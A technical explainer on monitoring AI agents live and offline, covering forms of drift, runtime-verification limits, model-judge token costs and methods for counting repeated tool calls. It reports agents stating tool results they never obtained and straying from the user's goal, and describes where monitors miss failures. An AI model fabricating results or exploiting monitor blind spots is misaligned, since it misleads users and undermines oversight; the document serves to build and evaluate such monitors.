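# Monitoring AI agents during a run and after it: cheap live checks and offline analysis

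## Agents, runs and the ways they drift

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. People use agents to write software, answer questions from databases, search the web and do office work, and a single task can take anywhere from three actions to several thousand. Over a long task, an agent can go wrong in ways that a single chatbot answer cannot. It can keep making the same request, lose track of what the user wanted, or base an hour of work on one wrong number. Monitoring an agent means checking for these problems, either while it works (a live check) or later, using stored records of its runs (offline analysis).

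### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that holds the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model can answer with a message to the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result (the observation) to the prompt and queries the model again. One round of model output, action and observation is a step. All the steps on one task make up a run, which papers also call a "trajectory" or "episode". The part of a run that has happened so far is the prefix.

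Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The first tool call and the closing message below are Bolin's; steps 2 and 3 are invented.

| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show the text of README.md | The file's text |
| 2 | List the source folder | Two subfolders, client and server |
| 3 | Write the diagram into README.md | File saved |
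| End | None: the model reports that it added a diagram | None: control returns to the user |

Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the model has no information about the run beyond what is in the prompt. The prompt grows at every step, and as it nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. This is context compression, which Bolin calls compaction. If the shorter version leaves something out, the agent has to fetch it again or work without it.

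Because each step builds on the history, an early mistake can spread. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) identify this accumulation of errors as a risk that a single model answer does not carry. Gurram (2026) measured the effect in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* by swapping one argument in a run's first tool call for a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Each altered run was compared with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 such pairs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call produced no error message, the rise was twice as large, at 44.7 percentage points.

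### What counts as drift

Drift is a departure, during a run or across runs, from the behaviour expected from the task or a healthy baseline. It can be hard to identify because most tasks can be done well in several ways. For example, the README agent could just as well list the source folder before it opens the file.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of drift. The definition uses the set of all faithful paths through a task, where two paths count as the same if they differ only in the order of independent reads or reach the same end state through different calls. Drift starts at step *d* if some path in the set matches the run at every step before *d*, and every path in the set conflicts with the run at *d* or somewhere later. An agent can return to useful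 work for a few steps and then drift again, so a healthy stretch doesn't prove that the drift is over.

Nobody has the full set of faithful paths for a real task, so monitors rely on stand-ins, such as a rule about suspicious patterns or a statistical model of typical healthy runs. These also flag harmless detours that the formal definition would allow.

### Six forms of drift

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) distinguishes six forms of agent failure: repeating a call, hitting a chain of tool errors, straying from the goal, absorbing corrupted content, inventing results, and stopping without finishing.

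An agent can drift by repeating itself. For example, it opens the README a second time when nothing has changed, and learns nothing. Reopening it after step 3 would not count as repetition, because the text is new. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, and got the same coordinates each time. Agents repeat themselves for different reasons. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, found that models prone to answering too early mostly repeated actions to re-check a result they still had (81% of their repeats). For models prone to stopping early, only 14% of repeats were re-checks, and most fetched information that compression had dropped. Agents repeat themselves more on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped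 in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more.

An agent can also make one tool error after another. For example, it may request a server file that does not exist, guess another path and fail again. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found calls to missing files, modules and the like in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three steps. In 30.3% of the traced cases, it never retried, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. Single errors are normal, though, and even a large number can be harmless in a long run. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, reports a logistics run that completed all 256 bookings with 170 tool errors among its 3,571 attempts.

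An agent can drift from its goal without making any errors. While reading the code, the README agent notices an outdated library and starts to upgrade it. Every call succeeds and none repeats, but the user never gets a diagram. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective. The paper reports that newer models mostly resist it, but many drift when given a history in which a weaker agent has already drifted.

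Corrupted content is harder to notice than a tool error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) contrasts obvious faults, such as a timeout or a missing tool, with a returned value that is wrong but in the usual format. Suppose the README still describes a payment server that the team deleted last year. The agent reads this in step 1 and draws the server. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer in their replies 68.0% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did so about half the time.

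*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a faulty read that returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. Across 2,100 runs with planted faults, partial data of this sort led to a confident wrong answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for refused access, which is harder to mistake for data.

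Kaynar and colleagues count the revenue figure as a fabrication. For monitoring, it is useful to separate it from a result with no tool output behind it, because the two need different checks. Comparing the agent's report with the tool output would catch an invented result but not the 32,000, which matches what the tool returned. The README agent would be inventing a result if it skipped step 3 and still reported that it had added a diagram. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run a single tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These were mostly older models, and the harness caused much of the problem. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call.

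An agent can also stop too soon, for instance after writing the heading "Architecture" with nothing under it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 11 of 81 required pages and submitted its work with 90% of its tool allowance left. When asked to confirm, it submitted again. The harness matters here too. On 50 finance tasks, the same model succeeded 18% of the time in the benchmark's standard harness and 84% in Codex, but the tool interface and the compression method both differed, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

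### Drift, failure and change over weeks

A run can fail without drifting. The README agent may read everything and stay on task but still draw a wrong diagram because it can't understand the code. A tool may also refuse access. Of the runs in which Kaynar and colleagues denied access to a resource, 78.1% ended with the agent reporting that the data was unavailable or giving no result. These runs count as failures because every task had another route to the answer, but an agent that looks for the data and reports that it could not get it has stayed on task.

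Drifting runs can still succeed. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, with compressed histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. Loops are associated with failure, but more than half of the looping runs succeeded, and a monitor that checked only for loops would miss every failure in the runs without them.

An agent's behaviour can also shift over weeks, even when no single run looks broken. The same README request might take four steps in March and nine in April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it shipped a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction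 to be brief, which lowered the score on one coding evaluation by 3%. Each change affected different users at different times, and the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation. The March 26 bug also made the agent forgetful and repetitive within sessions, so a slow change across runs and a loop inside one run can have the same cause.

A provider can alter a model, its hidden instructions or the routing of requests while the product name stays the same, so operators often cannot know that something has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one described in its safety documents. Such a change shows up only when someone compares many runs from before and after it.

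### What a monitor can read and what it can do

Telemetry is the measurable record of each step: tool name, errors, timing, output length and result text. The harness already handles this data and can log it. In the README run, telemetry is enough to show that step 3 happened. The model's messages, and any reasoning the provider passes on, reveal more about purpose, but something has to interpret them, often a second language model acting as a judge. This text may also be incomplete. Codex, for example, receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

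A few operators have the model itself and can also read its internals, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Dubey concedes that internals are better than telemetry where they are available, but argues that everyone else must choose between telemetry and nothing. Telemetry can't detect some faults. For example, a wrong number in the right format looks like a correct one, and only an outside reference can expose it.

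When a check fires, the monitor can record the event, warn, block a call or stop the run. Recording does not affect the agent and supports later analysis. A warning can go to a person or into the agent's prompt, where it might note that the README has not changed since the last read. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor similarly lets the agent revise and resubmit once after rejecting a suspect final answer, so a mistaken rejection is recoverable. Blocking happens before the harness executes a call. Shan and colleagues' detector checks at that point whether the files and modules that the call depends on exist.

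Timing matters most for calls that change something. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish between read-only drift and drift that writes. After a stray read, the harness can cut the history back to an earlier step and try again, though the same bad document may mislead the agent again. Cutting the history does not restore an overwritten README or recall an email.

### Recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC

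Three measures recur in tests of monitors. In an invented example, a monitor scores each of 100 runs from 1 to 3, with 3 the most suspicious. Of these runs, 20 failed and 80 were healthy.

| Score | Failing runs | Healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Recall is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags. Both depend on the score at which the operator sets the alarm. If the monitor flags only runs that score 3, it catches 8 of the 20 failing runs, or 40%, and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 healthy runs, or 5%. If it also flags runs that score 2, recall rises to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 25%.

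AUROC does not depend on an alarm level. It is the chance that a random failing run scores above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one failing and one healthy run. The failing run scores higher in 968 pairs and ties in 488, so AUROC is (968 + 244) / 1,600, or about 0.76.

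A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Dubey applied a monitor to 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected and got an AUROC of 0.745, close to that of the invented monitor. But with the alarm set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those at which half of all healthy runs would be flagged, while an operator has to use a single, fairly strict threshold.

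Precision, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on how common failure is. At the strict setting, 8 of the 12 alarms in the table are right. With 800 healthy runs instead of 80 and the same two rates, 8 of 48 alarms would be right.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per run or per step. A check that wrongly fires on 1% of steps, independently each time, will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of healthy 50-step runs.

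## What a check needs to see and what it costs

A check can run during a task only if the information it needs already exists. Whether it is practical to run at every step depends separately on how much computation it takes. Live checks often take little computation and offline analysis often takes a lot, but there are exceptions. A model judge that assesses every step of a live run uses a great deal of computation, while a short script can count the loops in thousands of stored runs with very little.

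### Information and computation

Some checks need only the current step, such as Dubey's comparison of each tool result with the formats the tool can return. A count of repeated calls needs the earlier steps of the run as well. Dubey's completion check, which looks for a last step that is empty or contains only a tool call, needs the finished run. An operator needs many runs to find out whether an agent makes more tool calls per task than it used to.

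The amount of computation a check needs varies separately from what it needs to see. *ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) monitors groups of cooperating agents with counts, comparisons of embeddings, and scores from a model judge. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Producing one takes a small model, so these comparisons usually need more computation than counts and much less than a judge. The table shows only the two extremes.

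| Information needed | Counting or a simple rule | A language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | Is the tool result in the expected format? | Does the web page just returned contain instructions aimed at the agent? |
| Prefix | How many calls repeat an earlier one? | Is the agent still working on what the user asked for? |
| Finished run | Does the total in the answer match the tool results? | How good were the plan and the final answer? |
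| Many runs | Has the number of tool calls per run gone up? | What do the failed runs have in common? |

Checks in the bottom row can be easy to compute but need data from more than one run. Chintada and colleagues divide the average number of tool calls in the latest 5 runs by the average in the latest 20. A ratio above 1 means that recent runs used more calls. Sometimes most of the compute goes into the extra runs needed to produce the data. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures of how agents improve through trial and error, includes a Memory Index, which compares the same agent's efficiency scores with and without access to its earlier steps by subtracting one from the other.

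A check can also need more information to set up than to run. Dubey's statistical monitor scores each step from the run so far in about 200 microseconds, but only after someone has fitted it to healthy runs. An operator launching a new agent has no healthy runs to fit the monitor to, but can count repeats from the first run.

### Updating a stored value

Many prefix checks can run without rereading the prefix. They keep a small summary of it and update the summary after each step, which is called incremental computation. One example is Chintada and colleagues' agent loop index, the share of calls that go to an agent already called in the same run. The monitor stores the names of the agents called so far, the number of calls and the number of repeats. After each new call, it looks up the agent's name, updates the stored values and divides the number of repeats by the number of calls.

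Updating a running count takes about as long at step 1,000 as at step 10. A script that recounted every step so far after each new one would process 5,050 steps over a 100-step run, instead of 100. A monitor can update an average the same way by storing a total and a count. Memory use can still grow, because a monitor that looks for repeated calls has to keep a signature of every distinct call.

A model judge has no exact equivalent. It could carry forward a written summary of the run, but the summary might omit a detail that matters later, as context compression can.

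Other quantities depend on steps that have not happened yet. When the README agent lists the source folder, nobody can be sure whether the step is useful until the agent draws the diagram. Chintada and colleagues also measure compactness, the number of steps in the shortest recent completed run divided by the number in the run being measured. They set it to zero for any unfinished run, so a zero during a run does not indicate waste.

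### What a prefix can prove

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running programs against formal requirements, have worked out exactly which violations a live monitor can detect. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts a monitor can give on the part of a run seen so far. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation meets the requirement, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

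Suppose the README agent must never write outside the project folder. The first stray write proves a violation, but no prefix of the run can prove that the agent will always comply. If the agent must eventually write the diagram, writing it proves compliance, but no prefix can prove a violation, because the agent could still write it at the next step. If the agent must read the README before writing to it, a prefix can prove either compliance or a violation. If a successful call must eventually follow every failed one, no prefix can prove either, because a later success and a later failure with no success after it both always remain possible.

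Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation, however long, could bring a verdict of true or false. A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. By this definition "eventually write the diagram" is monitorable, although a monitor could never report a violation of it. They tried 97 requirements from a collection of real software specifications and found that 43 could not be confirmed or refuted from any prefix. They built monitors for the other 54. Each monitor is a table of states and makes one move per new step, so it never rereads the prefix. Such a table can in theory be enormous, but these had roughly as many states as their requirements had symbols.

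The theory allows for programs that run forever, but an agent's run ends. Once it has ended, we can tell whether something that had to happen "eventually" happened. A check for an unfinished task is therefore easy on a stored run and, strictly speaking, impossible on a live one.

A deadline avoids the problem. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules whose every violation shows up within a finite number of steps. "Nobody is denied a resource forever" is not such a rule, but "nobody waits longer than a set maximum time" is. An operator could likewise require the README agent to write the diagram within 30 steps. The new rule is stricter than the original, so an agent that would have finished at step 35 now breaks it.

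Schneider's monitors also cannot enforce rules that compare runs. Whether secret information leaks into a program's output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, which a single run does not show. Checking whether a corrupted document changed an agent's answer requires the same kind of comparison, so Gurram paired each altered run with a clean one. Even when a violation is visible, the monitor may be unable to stop it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's analysis in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For instance, a harness can refuse to send an email but cannot control what a website returns.

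Loop detection has the same limits. Bauer and colleagues point out that seeing a program in the same state twice does not prove that it will cycle forever, because the monitor usually observes only part of the state. An agent that has made the same call five times may make a different one next, so a loop detector can report the repetition but cannot establish that the agent is stuck.

### How many tokens a judge reads

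The cost of a model judge depends mainly on how many tokens it processes. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. In a run of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a judge that reads the whole run so far after every step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. The total is 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2, or 5.05 million tokens.

If the judge reads only the latest five steps each time, the total is about a tenth of that. The first four readings cover 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, and the other 96 cover five each, for a total of 490 steps, or 490,000 tokens. A single reading of the finished run takes 100,000 tokens.

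The gap widens as runs get longer. At 200 steps, reading every prefix takes 20.1 million tokens, about four times as many as at 100 steps, while the token counts for the five-step window and the final reading only double. An agent's input grows the same way as the every-prefix total if its harness sends the whole history with every request. Over 100 steps, the agent reads about 4.95 million tokens of history, so adding a judge that reads every prefix roughly doubles the total input.

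A shorter window also limits what the judge can detect. With five steps, it cannot detect that step 60 repeats step 20, and it can detect that the agent has strayed from the goal only if someone adds the user's request to each reading. Reading the full prefix less often also saves tokens. Reading it every tenth step takes 550,000 tokens in total, not much more than the five-step window, but a problem can then go undetected for up to nine steps.

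### Caching and batch prices

Prompt caching can make rereading much cheaper. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges a lower rate for that part. The judge's input still totals 5.05 million tokens, and each prompt still has to fit within the model's input limit.

Providers also offer batch processing, which costs less because the customer doesn't need an immediate answer. The prices below are in dollars per million input tokens and come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's Gemini price list, as of autumn 2026.

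| Model | Standard input | Writing to the cache | Cached input | Batch input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31 | 0.75 | Storage fee of 0.50 per hour | 0.075 | 0.375 |

The write prices are for the shortest storage period, five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. The costs below use Fable 5.2's prices for the 100-step run and exclude the judge's instructions and answers.

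| What the judge reads | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix, every step | 5,050,000 | $40.40 | $1.99 |
| Full prefix, every tenth step | 550,000 | $4.40 | $1.09 |
| Latest five steps, every step | 490,000 | $3.92 | Almost no saving |
| Finished run, once | 100,000 | $0.80 ($0.40 in a batch) | Nothing to reuse |

Caching helps most when the judge reads every prefix, because each prompt is the previous one plus 1,000 new tokens. The judge's requests write 100,000 tokens to the cache once, for $1.00, and read 4.95 million from it, for $0.99. A sliding window gains almost nothing, because its first step changes every time. With caching, reading every prefix costs about half as much as using the window, even though the judge reads ten times as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra charges more for cached input, so reading every prefix costs $2.98, about three quarters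 of the cost of the window.

These savings require the judge's prompt to start with the same text each time, so a step number at the top would prevent a cache match. If a tool takes longer than the cache lasts, the next check has to write the whole prefix to the cache again, which costs $0.60 at step 60 with Fable 5.2. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each add $4.00, twice the cost of the cached input.

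The token count can still affect the price. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. In a 200-step run, the higher rate would apply to every full-prefix check after step 100. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache prices for that model double when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

The choice of judge can affect cost more than how often the judge reads the run. Even without caching, Haiku 5.5 could read every prefix of the 100-step run for about 50 cents, less than it would cost to have Fable 5.2 read the finished run once at the standard rate. However, a small model may not judge well enough.

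### Delay, storage and review time

A check's delay is separate from the amount of computation it needs. A completion check takes almost no computation, but it gives a result only when the run is over. Chintada and colleagues add delay on purpose by raising an alarm only if a problem shows up in several consecutive evaluations. If a monitor evaluates a run every five steps and requires three detections in a row, a problem first detected at step 20 triggers an alarm at step 30.

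Providers also charge for speed directly. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% if the customer can wait up to eight hours. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. Whether the agent has to wait for the monitor's verdict depends on how the operator connects the two.

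Chintada and colleagues measured running time, processor use and memory separately. On a simulated sales workflow, average running time rose by 5.7% with one model and 2.0% with another. Processor use rose by about 4.8% and memory use fell by about 2.6%. The system also diagnosed and tried to repair failing runs, so monitoring alone accounts for only part of these changes.

Logs take little storage if the harness records each step once. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that 10 kilobytes of web page come to about 2,500 tokens. At that rate, a 100,000-token run takes up about 400 kilobytes, and 10,000 such runs a day take up about 4 gigabytes. If the harness logs the full prompt at every step, it stores the same text repeatedly, and the daily total reaches about 200 gigabytes. Providers may also charge for keeping text in a cache. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google charges 5 cents to store 100,000 tokens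 for an hour, compared with 7.5 cents to process them again.

Human review can cost more than all of this. If an operator has 1,000 healthy runs a day and a free check with a 5% false-alarm rate, someone has to dismiss 50 false alarms a day, which takes five hours at six minutes each. Fable 5.2 could read the same 50 runs in a batch for about $20, if each is as long as the run above. Chintada and colleagues' detector, which needs no model call at each step, flagged 42% to 73% of healthy runs, depending on the task and model. Failures were common in these tests, so 71% to 83% of the alarms were still correct. If nine in ten runs were healthy, a team reviewing every alarm by hand would spend most of its time on false ones at the same false-alarm rates.

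## Counting exact repetitions

Counting repeats is among the live checks that need the least compute. The hard part is deciding when two steps count as the same and how many repeats should raise an alarm.

### What counts as the same step

A monitor compares steps by their signatures. A signature can contain the tool name alone, the name and arguments, or the name, arguments and observation. It can also combine the action with the state of the environment just before the agent acts.

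The invented trace below shows how this choice changes the count. The README agent reads some code, adds its diagram and waits for a remote server to build a preview of the page. "State" here means the contents of the project's files, which do not change while the agent waits.

| Step | Tool call | Observation | Tool name | Tool and arguments | Tool, arguments and observation | Action and state |
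|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read README.md | Original text | | | | |
| 2 | Read server.py | Server code | Repeat | | | |
| 3 | Read client.py | Client code | Repeat | | | |
| 4 | Read README.md | Original text | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| 5 | Write diagram into README.md | File saved | | | | |
| 6 | Read README.md | Text with diagram | Repeat | Repeat | | |
| 7 | Check preview | Still building | | | | |
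| 8 | Check preview | Still building | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| 9 | Check preview | Still building | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| 10 | Check preview | Ready | Repeat | Repeat | | Repeat |
| Total | | | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Only step 4 is wasted. The tool name alone also flags the first look at two source files. Adding the arguments clears those two files but still flags step 6, where the agent checks its own edit. Adding the observation clears step 6, because the text is new, and step 10, because the preview is ready. The state signature clears step 6 but not step 10, because the recorded state doesn't include the server's progress. All four signatures flag steps 8 and 9, when the agent is just waiting.

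Chen and colleagues compare steps by tool, arguments and observation. They write *a_t* for the tool call at step *t*, *o_t* for its observation, and κ for a function that puts a call into a standard form. The signature of step *t* is *x_t* = (κ(*a_t*), *o_t*). Step *t* is a repeat if *x_t* = *x_i* for some earlier step *i* < *t*, and a run loops if it contains at least one repeat. The two matching steps can be any distance apart, so the run above loops from step 4 onwards.

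A harness gets the observation only after the call has run, so this signature can identify a repeat but can't prevent it. The environment's state is available before the call, and Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stop Going in Circles* to monitor a small, fast model that picks actions from a list in text-based games. Their state signature covers facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are allowed. It leaves out the history and the step number, which change even when the agent is repeating itself. The harness counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and intercepts the third attempt.

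In one game the agent had to put a cool tomato in a microwave, but it had stored the tomato without cooling it. It examined the closed microwave, opened it, closed it, examined it again and then tried to examine it a third time. The harness intercepted that call at step 27. A rule requiring three identical calls in a row would not have triggered then, because only the last two examinations were consecutive.

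Text games display most of their state, which makes this signature easy to build. A coding harness could hash the project's files instead, but would miss changes on remote servers. A rougher substitute is to reset the counts whenever the agent changes something. ToolPulse, the monitor in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), does something similar for errors. It flags two failed calls close together if they used the same tool and produced the same error, unless the agent changed the program or its environment in between.

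### From a tool call to a count

For a signature made of the tool and its arguments, a harness can count repeats in five steps:

1. Put the call into a standard form. A model may write the arguments as `{"path": "README.md", "lines": 50}` once and as `{"lines":50,"path":"README.md"}` the next time. Sorting the argument names and removing optional spaces makes the two identical.
2. Hash the result. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and equal texts always get equal fingerprints. Two common functions are MD5, with 16-byte fingerprints, and SHA-256, with 32-byte ones.
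3. Look up the fingerprint in a table of earlier calls.
4. Add one to its count, or store it with a count of one if it is new.
5. Compare the count with a threshold, and raise an alarm if the count has reached it.

To include the observation, the harness waits for the tool's result and hashes it too. Ordinary processors can hash hundreds of megabytes a second, so a 10-kilobyte result takes tens of microseconds. Different texts can share a 16-byte fingerprint, but this practically never happens by accident.

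Most mistakes come from the standard form. Chen and colleagues adjust only for spacing and argument order, and require observations to match byte for byte. Under such a rule, "README.md" and "./README.md" are different arguments even though they name the same file. More aggressive clean-up can merge arguments that are actually different. For example, converting everything to lower case would merge "README.md" and "readme.md", which are separate files on most Linux systems.

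Some calls have no standard form because their arguments are not valid JSON, the format models usually use for them. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, includes a repeat detector in its software for building agents. The detector counts these calls too, so it catches a model that keeps sending the same invalid text.

### Streaks, windows and whole-run counts

The monitor also has to decide how far back to look.

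| Method | What it stores | Work per step | Repeats it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | The last signature and one count | One comparison | Any with another call in between |
| Streak per tool | The last signature and a count for each tool | One lookup | Any with a different call to the same tool in between |
| Sliding window | The latest signatures, for example 20, and their counts | One addition and at most one removal | Copies too far apart to fit in the window |
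| Whole run | Every distinct signature and its count | One lookup | None |

Memory is rarely a reason to choose one over another. Twenty MD5 fingerprints take 320 bytes, and 10,000 SHA-256 fingerprints take 320 kilobytes, plus some overhead for the table.

A streak of identical calls is the easiest count to interpret, but one different call resets it. OpenRouter counts a separate streak for each tool and resets it only when that tool's inputs change. If the agent alternates between reading the README and checking the preview, both streaks keep growing.

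A sliding window can catch repeated calls with more interruptions between them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a detector in the coding agent OpenDev that hashes each call's tool name and arguments with MD5 and keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints. It raises an alarm when any fingerprint appears three times in that window. If an agent keeps cycling through *n* different calls, the third copy of a call comes 2*n* steps after the first, so all three fit in the window only if 2*n* + 1 is at most 20. The detector can therefore catch cycles of at most nine calls.

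Bui's published pseudocode checks the highest count of any call in the window. If implemented as written, it would keep raising alarms after the agent had moved on to a different call, until the old copies left the window. Checking only the current call's count avoids this.

Counting over the whole run catches every exact repetition, but the counts also build up during healthy work. An agent that runs the same tests after each of 40 edits reaches a count of 40 if calls are matched on tool and arguments. Whole-run counts work better with a narrower signature, as in Chen and colleagues' definition, or for labelling stored runs.

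The same trace can trigger very different alarms. The alarms in the table below are only recorded, so they do not change what the agent does next.

| Rule | First alarm | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool, three times in a row | Step 3 | Reading a new source file |
| Same tool, arguments and observation as any earlier step | Step 4 | Rereading an unchanged file |
| Same tool and arguments, three times in the last 20 calls | Step 6 | Checking its own edit |
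| Same tool and arguments, three times in a row | Step 9 | Waiting for the preview |
| Same action in the same state, third attempt | Step 9 | Waiting for the preview |
| Same tool, arguments and observation, four times in a row | Never | |

Two of the rules flag the wasted read at step 4. The rule that allows no repeats flags it because the agent already had that text, and it also flags steps 8 and 9. The rule that compares only tool names flags it only because the agent is still reading files, which is also why it flagged the useful read at step 3. The other rules miss step 4 because one wasted read is below their thresholds. Missing it may be acceptable for a live monitor, since an unnecessary read does little harm and an alarm at step 6 could block useful work.

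Designers also have to decide when to reset a count. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, counts only what has happened since the user's last message. OpenRouter stores its streaks with the conversation, so they persist through a pause. A new message from the user cancels an order to stop but doesn't reset the streaks, so the detector can quickly catch a model that goes back to the same call.

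### Alternating calls and longer cycles

An agent can loop without making the same call twice in a row, for example by reading a file, listing a folder, then reading the same file and listing the same folder again. To catch this A-B-A-B pattern, a monitor can compare each call's signature with the one two steps earlier. In A-B-A-B-A-B, steps 3 to 6 all match, so four matches in a row mean three full rounds, as long as A and B differ.

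The same method works for longer cycles. For a cycle of *p* steps, the monitor compares each step with the one *p* steps earlier, and (*k* − 1) × *p* matches in a row indicate *k* full rounds. Checking every length from 2 to 10 takes nine comparisons per step and requires storing the last ten signatures.

OpenHands flags two alternating action-observation pairs after six cycles. For agents that operate a computer by clicking, the signature must also include the click's position, because almost every action uses the same tool. *CANDID* (2026), a system for such agents, compares actions and their target coordinates, and looks back over at least eight actions for cycles. If the rule finds a pattern, a model must then confirm that the agent is stuck.

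Sequitur, an algorithm from 1997, finds repeated patterns with no maximum length. *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences* (Nevill-Manning and Witten) describes how it rewrites a sequence as a set of short rules, called a grammar. No pair of neighbouring symbols may appear more than once in the grammar, and every rule must be used at least twice.

The worked example translates easily into agent actions. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits, tests, reads, edits, searches, reads, edits and tests, or *s r e t r e s r e t* for short.

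- After the sixth action, the pair *r e* has appeared twice. Sequitur creates the rule A = *r e* and shortens the sequence to *s* A *t* A.
- After the ninth action, *r e* appears again and becomes A. Now *s* A appears twice, so Sequitur creates B = *s* A, and the sequence becomes B *t* A B.
- After the tenth action, B *t* appears twice and becomes a new rule, C. This leaves B with only one use, so Sequitur removes it and writes C out as *s* A *t*.

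The result is C A C, which means the agent ran the full search-read-edit-test routine twice, with an extra read and edit in between. Sequitur processes each action as it arrives and finds repeated pairs with a hash table, so its total time and memory grow linearly with the length of the run. The 1997 version handled 50,000 symbols per second, or about 20 microseconds each.

A repeated pattern is not necessarily a loop, as this example shows. Sequitur also does not count overlapping pairs, so it creates no rule for three identical symbols in a row. Yang and colleagues therefore combine it with a separate check for three identical calls. They report a cycle only if a pattern of at least two actions occurs three times in a row at the end of the run so far.

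The choice of symbols matters at least as much as the algorithm. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues first gave Sequitur only tool names. It found few loops, and the names alone could not separate reasonable iteration from unproductive repetition. Their final version uses labels such as "search", "edit" and "test run with failure". Across 1,080 bug-fixing runs, it raised 48 alarms, of which a model judge rated 29 valid and 19 invalid. One likely reason for the invalid alarms is that productive debugging often alternates between edits and failed tests, and the labels do not record whether each edit tried something new.

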